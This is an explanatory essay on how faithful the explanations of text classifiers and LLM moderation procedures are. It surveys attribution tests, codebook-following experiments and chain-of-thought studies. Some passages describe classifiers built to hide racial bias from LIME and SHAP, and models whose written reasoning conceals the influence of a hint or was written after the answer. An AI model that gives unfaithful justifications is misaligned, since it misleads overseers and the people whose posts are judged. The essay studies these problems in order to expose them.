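| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 75.0% |

The rules therefore don't reproduce about one decision in nine, or one in four for sarcasm. They are also less readable than they look, because the word that names a variable is usually missing from the text. On average, it appeared in only 9.8% of activations. In the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for example, the word "soooo" activated the variable named "amazing".

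High fidelity is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two systems that are usually right will usually agree. When Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's outputs, fidelity barely changed, at 88.7%. The harder test is whether a stand-in also reproduces the classifier's mistakes, which are the decisions people most need explained. On the 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong, the original rules matched the classifiers' outputs 66.2% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the literal words.

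Fidelity can rise while the evidence an explanation cites becomes less accurate. Gao and colleagues trained a small separate model to predict the 16 variables from the text, so that the rule could run without the original classifier. When they also trained this model to match the classifier's verdicts, fidelity reached 93.3%, but the model predicted the variables less accurately than a version trained only to predict them.

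Still, the rules capture something the classifiers use. The researchers took the variable with the most influence on a decision, deleted the words that had activated it, and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. It did so 12.45 percentage points more often than after random deletions. In one toxic message, the words "dark" and "shameless" had activated the variable "hate", and deleting them changed the classifier's decision.

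### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation method that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell which of its explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

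Rudin adds that a stand-in model built to explain a classifier can match its outputs for different reasons. She imagines a classifier that uses age and criminal history to predict whether people will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a stand-in could predict the classifier's outputs fairly well with a rule about race. It would then wrongly attribute a black defendant's prediction to his race, which the classifier never used.

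The argument is sound for explanations that claim to describe the whole model, but a narrower statement, such as "If you delete 'biopsy', the label changes", can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything the classifier does. Anyone who can run both the model and the stand-in can also find some of the 10% by checking where their labels differ, and withhold the explanation in those cases. Where the labels agree, they still can't tell whether the reasons match, and a person who has only received a decision usually can't run either one.

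The best reply to Rudin is that a partial explanation can reveal an error. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) had a model sort 5,000 medical abstracts into five categories. It correctly classified 74.5% to 85.7% of the abstracts in each of the four specific categories, such as neoplasms (tumours), but only 6% of those in the "general" category. The researchers used SHAP to examine five of these errors. One abstract was about whether patients could safely go home on the day of a lung biopsy, and the word "biopsy" had pushed the model towards neoplasms. A developer can see that this is a bad reason, and check how the model classifies other abstracts that mention biopsies, without a complete account of the model.

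The other cases were less clear. In one, the words that drove the prediction were "malignancy", "tumor" and "carcinoma", but the abstract described infected cells turning cancerous, so the dataset's label may be wrong. In another, about throat infections, "it" and "diagnose" scored highest, which gives no clear way to fix the error.

Rudin's argument is therefore a strong objection to presenting a post-hoc explanation as *the reason* for a decision, but a much weaker objection to using it to look for faults. She proposes calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would suit their use in looking for faults. She also believes that readable models would be as accurate, but that is a separate question.

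### Deletion tests

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in law a plausible but unfaithful explanation can make a biased or arbitrary decision look principled. Researchers test the classifier because asking lawyers whether they like an explanation would not expose this problem.

The usual test measures comprehensiveness, which is the fall in the score when the highest-ranked words are deleted, and sufficiency, which is the fall when only those words remain. Comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency small. Delaunay measured both on 100 texts with the smallest of his models, deleting between 1% and 50% of the words. On the triage notes, the probability of the chosen category fell by an average of 0.464 with LIME's ranking, 0.453 with KernelSHAP's and 0.433 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.056 when the words were ranked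 at random. Keeping only the top words from LIME or KernelSHAP gave a slightly higher probability than the full note.

So the rankings do find words that matter to the model, although the model put only 63.7% of the triage notes in the right category.

Deletion tests leave broken sentences unlike anything in the model's training data, so the damage itself may cause some of the fall. When Delaunay replaced words with a placeholder instead of deleting them, the effect of removing random words doubled to 0.111. The tests also favour methods that work by deleting words, because the same operation both produces and tests the ranking.

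This may have helped SHAP in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), where Shapley-based methods scored best on text, followed by gradient-based methods. The weakest methods used only attention, the weights that control how much each token's numbers draw on those of other tokens. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) found the more basic fault that some methods, including two that use attention, ranked the words of a text in almost the same order whichever label they were supposed to explain. Rudin had made the same complaint about images, citing an example where the highlighted regions were essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

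The direction of a feature's effect is harder to get right than its importance. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 internal features of a language model, then altered each feature to see how the output changed. The correlation between a feature's attribution and the size of its effect was only 0.26 to 0.28, and the sign of the attribution had no reliable relationship to the direction of the effect. The study tested internal features rather than words, but people also read the plus and minus signs on words as the direction of their effect.

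### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows which words a classifier used in an ordinary text, so a strange attribution could be an error in the explanation or an accurate account of a classifier that relies on an irrelevant word. Delaunay gives the example of a woman who has been seizing for more than five minutes and is in shock. KernelSHAP ranked "seizing" first, which makes sense, but ranked "emergency" second, ahead of "clammy". "Emergency" comes from the phrase "presents to the emergency department", which doesn't distinguish her from any other patient there.

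To remove the doubt, Delaunay instructed the models to classify a routine note as needing immediate care if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". He counted only the cases in which the model followed the instruction. When there was one code word, every method ranked it first. He also tested notes containing two or three code words, any one of which was enough, and KernelSHAP found all of them in both cases. With two words, LIME found 89.3% and leave-one-out 71.4%. With three, LIME found 57.1% and leave-one-out 64.3%, compared with 40.5% for a random ranking.

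This is good evidence that KernelSHAP can find influential words. But the planted rules are much simpler than the patterns a classifier learns from thousands of examples, and even a perfect list of code words doesn't show whether the rule joined them with "and" or "or".

### Disagreement between methods

If several explanation methods describe the same thing, they should mostly highlight the same words. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) applied six methods to a classifier of news stories and compared the 11 words that each ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words held the same position in both lists. Gradient-based methods agreed more with one another. The study also surveyed 25 practitioners, 24 of whom thought that the raw scores of different methods couldn't be compared but expected the top words and their order to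 match.

That study used an older type of classifier, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) again found that gradient-based methods ranked words similarly and that LIME diverged from them. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues compared the top 20 words from five methods using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words on both lists by the number on either. The average was 0.27, so two lists of 20 typically shared eight or nine words. They suggest that agreement falls where the model is less accurate, which would make low agreement a useful warning sign. But they compared only five abstracts, one per category, which is too few to establish this.

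Even a single method can give different explanations of the same text, because it depends on a random sample of altered texts. In Delaunay's test on ten texts, the correlation between rankings from 512 and 1,024 altered texts was 0.81 to 0.84 for KernelSHAP and about 0.79 for LIME.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how the classifier's output changes when one word is removed, SHAP averages a word's effect over many shortened versions of the text, and gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word. A moderator who sees highlighted words on a screen doesn't know which of these was measured, even though the choice of method partly determines the explanation.

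Explanations are more stable when averaged over many texts. *CALM* (2026) averaged SHAP and LIME scores over a whole test set and found that the two methods largely agreed on the most influential words, including "terrorist", "criminals" and "sexist". This agreement is reassuring about explanations of the classifier's overall behavior, but less so about the explanation for why a particular post was removed.

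### Classifiers built to mislead

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to hide anything. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer could build a classifier that decided real cases by race or sex alone while its explanations pointed to a harmless feature. In the simplest version, LIME ranked a harmless feature first in 91% to 100% of test cases and SHAP did so in 84% to 100%, depending on the data.

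The data were tables about defendants, communities and borrowers, not texts, so these rates may not carry over to text classifiers. But the result shows that a benign explanation from someone with a motive to deceive doesn't prove the classifier is benign.

### An impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that feature attribution has limits even when everyone is honest. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. *Linearity* means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

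Suppose that someone wants to use an attribution to decide whether small changes to a feature would affect the output. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting that there is none, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any way of reading the attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

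Tossing a coin also achieves 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the example and any attribution value, some model has both. This is possible because the attribution also depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline, far from the example, and that behaviour can be adjusted freely. In classifiers A and B, for example, "threat" has the same attribution, but removing it has opposite effects.

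The theorem holds when features vary continuously and the class of models is flexible enough to include the awkward cases, as neural networks are. The numbers that represent a word inside a model vary continuously, but a feature that records only whether a word is present has two values, and the proof doesn't directly cover that case. The theorem also describes the worst case, and the models that training actually produces might not be as bad.

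Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. In nearly all of the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at telling whether the feature mattered locally. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the experiments used text, and in Delaunay's tests with planted rules, SHAP located the decisive words very well. These findings are compatible because finding the words that matter somewhere in a calculation is easier than predicting what a particular change will do.

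They recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the model directly, as many times as necessary. This can take many queries when the features are continuous. In one of their examples, reliably checking whether a model responds to ten pixels takes about 20,000. A question about text can take only one. Someone who wants to know whether a post would have stayed up without the word "threat" can delete the word and rerun the classifier.

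### What attributions are good for

Attributions are most useful to a developer who suspects that something is wrong but doesn't know where to look. Suppose a moderation classifier has learned to treat "Muslim" or "gay" as a sign of hate speech because those words were common in the hateful posts it was trained on. It may still score well on a test set with the same bias. If the developer averages each word's attributions over several thousand harmless posts, the identity terms should rank near the top, even if nobody thought to check them in advance.

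Results for the undisguised classifiers in the experiments by Slack and colleagues support this use. Before the researchers disguised a classifier that used only race to classify defendants, LIME gave race a score of −0.42 in one example and the other features an average score of zero.

The developer can then check the suspicion without relying on the attribution. "I'm Muslim and I love this recipe" should get nearly the same score as "I'm Lutheran and I love this recipe". If the scores differ across many such pairs, the developer has established the fault, and can add harmless examples to the training data and run the same pairs again.

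Moderators also use highlighted words to help with borderline posts, according to *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026). The paper compares the highlights with the words that human annotators marked, separately for posts about different groups. It argues that a classifier can be equally accurate for two groups but give worse explanations for one of them. A developer who relies on highlights to find faults could then miss more of them in posts about that group. The swaps are therefore worth running for every group the policy protects, including those whose names get low attributions.

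## Is a procedure still transparent when a language model answers its questions?

Suppose a platform's procedure has two questions, whether a post refers to a protected group and whether it dehumanizes that group, and the platform removes the post if both answers are yes. Anyone can read that rule, but if an LLM answers the questions, only the step from the answers to the decision is transparent by design.

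How much this matters depends on whether the model applies the question as written. An LLM has learned an everyday meaning of "protest" or "hate speech" from its training data and may apply that instead of the experts' definition. In easy cases, both give the same label. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, point out that experts define the same word differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO, PLOVER's predecessor, excludes them from its protest category. A model that gives a supportive rally the same label under both codebooks is not following at least one of them.

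### One prompt or separate calls

A developer can put all the criteria into one prompt and ask for a label, as users of gpt-oss-safeguard do. Or the developer can send the model each question in a separate call and combine the answers with ordinary code, as ZSP's tree does with its NLI scores.

A single prompt leaves a record of the criteria, the label and any reasoning the model wrote, but the label need not follow from the model's answers to the criteria, as with the severity scores that Patil and colleagues requested. Separate calls leave a record of the answer to each question and the code that turned the answers into a label. Anyone can rerun one question or compare the model's answers to it with an expert's. Rewording the third question can't change the answer to the fifth, because each question is sent in its own call.

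Some systems fall between the two. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) built a guardrail, a model that screens chatbot conversations against a list of rules. The model runs ten internal steps that produce numbers instead of words, then returns a verdict with the number of any rule broken, such as "unsafe, policy 3". A reader learns which rule the model cites, but not what in the conversation led it to cite that rule.

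A drawback of separate calls is that the model no longer sees the neighbouring definitions. In preliminary experiments, Halterman and Keith found that making one call per category was no more accurate than using a single prompt and took much more computing time. They suspect that the model needs to see the other categories to apply each one correctly. For example, a model given only the definition of an assassination may apply it to a drone strike, although the codebook has a separate category for drone assassinations. Ordered rules can prevent this error by checking for drones first, but only if the experts foresee the overlap. The experiments are weak evidence about decision trees, because each call covered a whole category rather than one condition within it.

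### Changing the codebook to see what the model follows

When the written definition and a model's own concept of the category usually give the same label, accuracy can't show which one the model applies. Researchers therefore keep the text fixed, change the criteria, and check whether the model's label fits the new ones.

| Change to the criteria | What a model that follows them should do |
|---|---|
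| Reverse or shuffle the entries | Keep every label the same |
| Replace the label names with placeholders such as LABEL_1 | Return the placeholder attached to the matching definition |
| Reassign the names, so that the definition of protest is headed MOBILIZE | Label a hunger strike MOBILIZE |
| Exclude texts that mention an elephant from a category | Drop the category only if the text mentions an elephant |
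| Delete the only rule that a text breaks | Change the verdict from unsafe to safe |

He and colleagues made the first three changes. Adding short definitions to the label names raised mean macro-F1 from 0.457 to 0.574. Enriching the codebook with worked examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. One such rule codes peacekeepers sent to help as AID, not MOBILIZE. All four models did best with the enriched version, so the models were making some use of what the experts had written.

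Reversing the order of the entries in the enriched codebook changed 21.2% of the labels, which is harder to reconcile with rule adherence. With the short codebook, 25.5% changed. Accuracy with the enriched codebook hardly moved, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because about as many labels became right as became wrong, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed the changes. If the texts had been posts under review, dozens of people would have received a different decision because of the order of the entries. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help, since reversal then changed 25.6% of the labels.

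When placeholders replaced the category names, the enriched codebook scored 0.519 on weighted F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores weighted by class size. A prompt with one labelled example per category and no definitions scored only 0.152. The models can therefore match many texts to definitions without relying on familiar category names.

When He and colleagues reassigned the category names to different definitions, weighted F1 fell to between 0.064 and 0.191, depending on the prompting method. For a text reporting that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree, the model still returned THREATEN, although the definition of a threat was now headed AID.

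These very low scores are easy to over-interpret because He and colleagues changed the headings of the entries but left the original names in the general instruction, in some definitions and in the examples of how to answer. The instruction still said, for instance, that a protest to request something counts as PROTEST, so a model that returned PROTEST could have been following that sentence. The researchers acknowledge that the test can't separate the influence of familiar names from the effect of conflicting instructions. The reversal test has no such conflict, so it is the better evidence, although the study gives no margins of error for it and didn't test human coders with the same changes.

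Halterman and Keith designed these tests as part of a set of seven and ran them on a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did well on the simplest tests, such as naming a category when given its exact definition, but poorly on the elephant test. For that test, the researchers added a note to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. A model had to get all four combinations of original and altered codebook and document right, because a model that ignores the exclusion still gets three of them right.

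Real codebooks contain exclusions of the same kind. In one for party manifestos, the category for support of welfare excludes education, but Mistral-7B still returned that category for a sentence in favour of more education funding. In one comparison on the Pakistan codebook, the model scored higher when the researchers removed the definitions and left only the names.

### Deleting the rule that a text breaks

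Li and colleagues used the deletion test on three models: Qwen3-4B, which is a general-purpose model, a version of it that writes out its reasoning first, and DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail trained to apply rules that users supply. For each conversation that broke a rule, they deleted only the rules it broke and left the rest of the list. The verdict changed to safe in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% for the version with reasoning, and 36% for DynaGuard-8B.

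Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends a particular share, and rule 3 is the only rule against this. If rule 3 is removed, the reply breaks no rule. If the model still labels the reply "unsafe", rule 3 was not necessary for that verdict, and a notice citing it would give the wrong reason. The model may have relied on its general idea of unsafe content, or misread another rule.

A language model may also react more to the presence of a list of rules than to the rules themselves. When Li and colleagues deleted every rule, the models mostly called everything safe, and F1 for detecting violations fell below 6%. DynaGuard-8B evidently uses the policy, since it needs one to find anything unsafe, but it doesn't depend enough on the particular rule.

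A flipped verdict shows that the rule mattered, but the model could be responding only to the rule's topic. It might, for example, flag a reply that only explains what a share is. Li and colleagues also don't say whether they excluded conversations that a model had already called safe with the full list. If they didn't, a model that called everything safe would have a flip rate of 100%. This could have inflated the rate for Qwen3-4B, which missed most violations in a related test, so its 64% is hard to interpret. DynaGuard-8B's result is poor either way, because counting such conversations could only have raised its rate.

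The specialised training may have caused the problem. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the Pakistan data from 0.53 to 0.82 by training it on labelled examples that included the codebook, but such a gain can come from learning which texts usually get which label. Li and colleagues think that something similar weakened DynaGuard-8B's ability to read rules. To fix this, they trained their own guardrail on rule lists that almost never repeated. On a benchmark with shuffled lists and deleted rules, it was right 72.2% of the time, only slightly more than the 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B, which is twice its size.

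A procedure that asks each question in a separate call avoids part of the problem. In a checklist where any yes is enough, deleting a question also deletes its answer. The post then stays flagged only if another question gets a yes, and the trace shows which one. The order of the questions can't affect the answers, and the model doesn't need to see the label names. The model can still ignore an exclusion within a question or use a word's ordinary meaning instead of the written definition, so developers would need to run the elephant test on each question. These advantages follow from the design, but the three studies didn't test them, because their prompts contained whole codebooks or lists of rules.

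### Reasons that the model writes

Many systems ask the model to write out its reasoning before it gives a label (chain of thought). The result looks like a trace. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), it is one only if information from the prompt reaches the answer solely through the written reasoning. The reasoning should be sufficient (it determines the answer), complete (it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer) and necessary (altering it changes the answer). A model would fail the last condition if it settled on "hateful" as soon as it had read a post and then wrote a justification to fit, because changing the justification would not change the label.

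Code that combines separate answers rules out a shortcut from the text to the label, but not a shortcut within each answer.

Researchers often look for shortcuts by planting a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews an experiment in which the prompt suggested an answer. The models usually chose that answer, and their justifications almost never mentioned the hint's influence, though they would often have answered differently without it. In another case, the prompt posed a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of the model's internal calculations indicated that it had worked backwards from 4 to find the intermediate value it needed. If a prompt mentioned that a user had reported a post as hate speech, a moderation model could similarly work backwards from that label.

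Models trained to reason at length do better, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that when they rely on a hint, their explanations mention it less than 20% of the time. The problem also occurs without hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning models produced when they gave opposite answers to the same question on different occasions. For most models, with GPT-4o the exception, the reasoning was almost as similar as when the answers matched, and only the final attribution changed. High similarity isn't conclusive, because two arguments about one question share most of their words and may differ in a single decisive step. But a reader who checked only the steps before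 the final attribution could not have predicted the answer.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, but that models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Written reasoning is therefore less likely to be faithful in classification, because a model can often label a short post without intermediate steps.

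A language model can correctly explain how a rule applies to a case and still reach its answer in some other way. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, trained LLMs to imitate simple classifiers with known rules, such as one that multiplies eight numbers by fixed weights and checks whether the sum is positive. They requested the answer and the explanation separately. One model, Phi-4, wrote explanations that worked through the sum and reached the right class every time, but its direct answers were right only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. When the model first wrote a short sequence of intermediate results and then based both the answer and the explanation on it, its answers were right 94.5% of the time and agreed with the explanations 99.5% of the time.

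Guiding the reasoning can make labels more accurate without making the stated reasons more reliable. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, gave open models the definition of antisemitism published by the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, with its examples, and 11,315 tweets that people had labelled under it. Their guided prompt has five steps:

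1. Break down the post to understand how the author writes.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation and news reporting.
3. Check whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the definition and its examples.
5. Judge whether the author's stance towards the Jewish community is favourable.

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 0.66 for antisemitic posts, compared with 0.57 when the prompt only asked it to think step by step. The researchers then left out one step at a time. Leaving out the second, third or fifth made the models worse, but leaving out the fourth, which asks whether the post matches the definition, may have made most of them better. A moderator would cite that fourth step to justify removing a post. The definition stayed in the prompt, so the models could still have used it without the instruction.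 Even so, the result is a reason not to treat "this post matches the definition" as the step that decided the label.

The reasoning and the verdict can also contradict each other. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, call it under-enforcement when a guardrail's reasoning identifies a harm but its verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement when the reasoning supports a harmless reading but the verdict is "unsafe". They trained models to avoid both, and used another model to score whether the reasoning applied the policy and supported the verdict. On harmful requests, the larger model's score rose from 8.02 to 9.39 out of 10, but the researchers had used the same kind of score to select the training examples.

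Consistency is also weaker than faithfulness. To produce the training examples, Wang and colleagues gave a larger model the correct verdict and asked it to write reasoning that led to that verdict. Li and colleagues did the same. Both guardrails therefore learned from reasons written after the verdict was known, which is how one would train a model to write convincing justifications.

A developer can at least test whether the evidence quoted in a reason affected the classification. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, mask the words that an explanation quotes and measure how much the model's probability of "hateful" changes. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the quotation scores 0.6. An explanation that quotes the whole post scores zero, because masking everything would not show which words mattered. This is a deletion test of the kind used for feature attribution, so some of the change may come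 from the damage to the sentence. The test can still catch explanations that quote words with no influence, which Hu and Lee found to be common among smaller models.

### How errors add up

Each question gives the model another chance to make an error. If each answer is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that every answer is right is 0.95⁴, or 81%, for four questions and 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, for ten. For all ten answers to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

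How much a model's wrong answers affect the label depends on how the procedure combines the answers. Suppose a checklist has ten questions, any yes flags a post, and the model gets each answer wrong 5% of the time, independently. The checklist then flags 40% of harmless posts, because a harmless post is cleared only if all ten answers are right. If 10 posts in 1,000 break one rule each, the checklist flags nearly all of them, along with about 397 harmless ones. If the procedure instead requires ten yeses, it flags far fewer harmless posts but misses 40% of the posts that meet every condition.

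A label can also be right for the wrong reason. For example, a post may break rule 2, but the model outputs "no" for that rule and wrongly outputs "yes" for rule 5. The trace accurately records what led to the removal, but the person who wrote the post gets the wrong reason for it. Label accuracy therefore overstates how often the reasons are correct.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a sarcastic or ambiguous post can lead the model to answer several questions wrongly. Suppose one text in ten is hard, and each answer is right 59% of the time on hard texts and 99% of the time on the others. Average accuracy is still 95%, but most of the errors are in the hard texts.

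| How the errors fall | Four answers all right | Ten answers all right |
|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same text | 80% | 50% |
| Independently | 81% | 60% |
| Mostly on the hard tenth of texts | 88% | 81% |
| Always on the same texts | 95% | 95% |

Dependence between errors thus makes a completely correct trace more likely, but it also makes errors harder to catch by asking another model. Patel and colleagues examined 260 posts that all eight of their models had misclassified in the same way. Some mentioned the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose nickname resembles an antisemitic slur. A majority vote would have confirmed these mistakes. This evidence concerns different models answering the same question. Developers would have to measure how far one model's errors on different questions coincide in their own procedure.

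An early gate question lowers the false-alarm rate, but almost entirely for posts that mention no protected group. Suppose the first question on the checklist is whether the post refers to a protected group, and nine further questions follow only if the answer is yes. With independent errors, the nine questions alone would flag 37% of harmless posts. The gate reduces this to 1.8% for posts that mention no group, because a false alarm now also requires a wrong answer at the gate. For harmless posts that do mention a group, the rate is still 35%.

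The gate also creates a single point of failure, because no later question can correct a wrong "no" there. A post that breaks one of the nine rules gets through 3.3% of the time without the gate and 8.2% with it. Where missing a case is worse than a false alarm, as in triage, the experts can word the gate broadly so that doubtful texts go on to the later questions.

### Words with open texture

This arithmetic assumes that each question has a right answer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules can't guarantee one. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars and buses, but people can disagree about whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart called this feature of language "open texture". A general word has clear cases and borderline cases, and its meaning doesn't settle whether it applies to the borderline ones. The rule's makers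 didn't foresee the toy car and hadn't decided between quiet in the park and children's enjoyment of it, so whoever applies the rule has to make that choice.

"Dehumanizing" works the same way. The word clearly applies to a post that calls an ethnic group vermin, but it is unclear whether it applies to a post that says migrants are "flooding" a town or one that calls a foreign government's officials robots. An LLM answers each case with a plain yes or no, so the trace records a choice about the word's meaning as if it were a finding about the post.

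Experts can replace a vague term like "dehumanizing" with narrower questions, such as whether the post compares members of a group to animals, insects or disease. This leaves fewer borderline cases, but someone must still decide whether "flooding" compares people to anything. The questions will also miss dehumanizing language that the experts didn't anticipate, such as comparisons to robots.

Human coders have the same difficulty. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one concept from each of 14 political science studies. They each coded 100 texts per concept, independently and without discussing difficult cases, and gave 13 LLMs the same instructions. They measured agreement among the three humans with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning,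 0.75 for taxes and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric.

In the seven studies where the human coders agreed more with one another, their average alpha was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the humans averaged 0.28 and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another far more on the texts that had divided the humans. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a difference between a model and a human coder often comes from an ambiguous text or rule and shouldn't automatically count as the model's error.

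The human benchmark was modest. The coders were the researchers themselves, who had no training on the specific tasks and had reconstructed the codebooks from published articles. A trained team would probably have agreed more. A model's agreement with humans also doesn't show that it followed the codebook's rules, since people and models may share the same ordinary idea of a concept and both neglect the definition.

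Nakamura and colleagues removed much of the disagreement in one case by rewriting the codebook for identifying discussion of an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between the humans and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions, so instructions that help people can overload a weak model.

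Open texture may also explain some of the labels that changed when He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their codebook. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most models, small changes to a prompt altered labels more often on texts that humans disagreed about. If the labels that changed in the codebook test were mostly for borderline cases, either reading was defensible. Even so, a human coder who switched readings because of the order of the entries would have trouble defending the change.

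Nakamura and colleagues propose that researchers report a range. If 27 of 100 texts clearly meet a definition and 10 are ambiguous, the share that meets it lies between 27% and 37%. But someone whose post is ambiguous needs a decision, which a range doesn't provide. A procedure can allow the answer "unclear" and send such posts to a moderator, who then knows that the definition doesn't settle the case and can record why they chose one reading.

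## How much accuracy and speed does a readable structure cost?

Developers often choose an opaque classifier because they expect a readable one to make more mistakes. Rudin argues that many problems involve no trade-off between accuracy and readability, and that developers who look for an accurate, readable model will often find one. Her argument depends on how many good models a dataset allows.

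### Many good models

The statistician Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect" for cases in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If the best model of loan repayment is 74% accurate and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is at least 73% accurate. Rudin reasons that a large and varied set probably contains at least one model that people can read.

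*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which a simpler model of nearly the same accuracy must exist, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains the geometry. Suppose that every complex model differs from some simple model by a distance of at most δ. If the Rashomon set (the set of models with close to the best accuracy) contains a ball of radius δ around a complex model, it also contains a simple model. If it contains several such balls with centres at least 2δ apart, each ball has its own simple model. A larger Rashomon set can hold more of these balls, and so more simple models.

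*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the Rashomon effect to noise. Whether a borrower repays depends on illnesses and layoffs that no application form records, so no model can be much more accurate than the rest. Noise also leads analysts to choose simpler kinds of model, because complex ones fit random patterns in the training data.

Nobody can list every model in a Rashomon set, but according to a rule of thumb reported in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the set is probably large if several very different kinds of model score about the same.

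Much of the evidence that readable models can be accurate comes from tabular data. One competition's organisers believed that no model of their data could be both readable and accurate, but researchers later found models that were. Each column in a table already means something, such as age or number of late payments, so a short formula over the columns is readable. The raw inputs of a text are just words, and a short rule about words can't tell "a threat" from "not a threat" unless someone adds an exception for "not".

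Grari and colleagues report results for several models on film reviews. A small decision tree that tested for individual words classified 66.8% of the reviews correctly. RuleFit, which learns short if-then rules about words, reached 75.2%. BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models that read words in context, reached 90.2% and 92.7% after fine-tuning. By the rule of thumb, a search for an accurate simple model is unlikely to succeed here. The theorem still holds, but its condition isn't met, because short rules about words don't closely approximate what the language models compute.

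The argument is more promising if the simple model's inputs are answers to questions instead of words. Ten yes-or-no answers about each post form a table with ten columns, and a small decision tree over those columns may be as accurate as any other model that uses them. Accuracy can still suffer earlier, when someone chooses the questions and when the language model answers them.

### Ten questions about hate speech

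Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, built a classifier of this kind. They compared definitions of hate speech from five organisations, including the United Nations and UNESCO, and five platforms, and condensed them into ten questions:

1. Does the text target anyone because of a protected characteristic?
2. Is it derogatory towards them because of that characteristic?
3. Does it use slurs or negative stereotypes?
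4. Does it dehumanise or demonise a group?
5. Does it blame a group for society's problems?
6. Does it call for excluding a group or denying it rights?
7. Does it threaten a group or wish it harm?
8. Does it call on others to attack a group?
9. Is the speaker serious, and not quoting, reporting or joking?
10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked?

An LLM answers each question in a separate call, using a prompt that contains a short explanation of the question and a few worked examples. The LLM is never asked whether the text is hate speech. If it refuses to answer or doesn't follow the required format, the program uses whichever of "yes" and "no" the LLM gives the higher probability.

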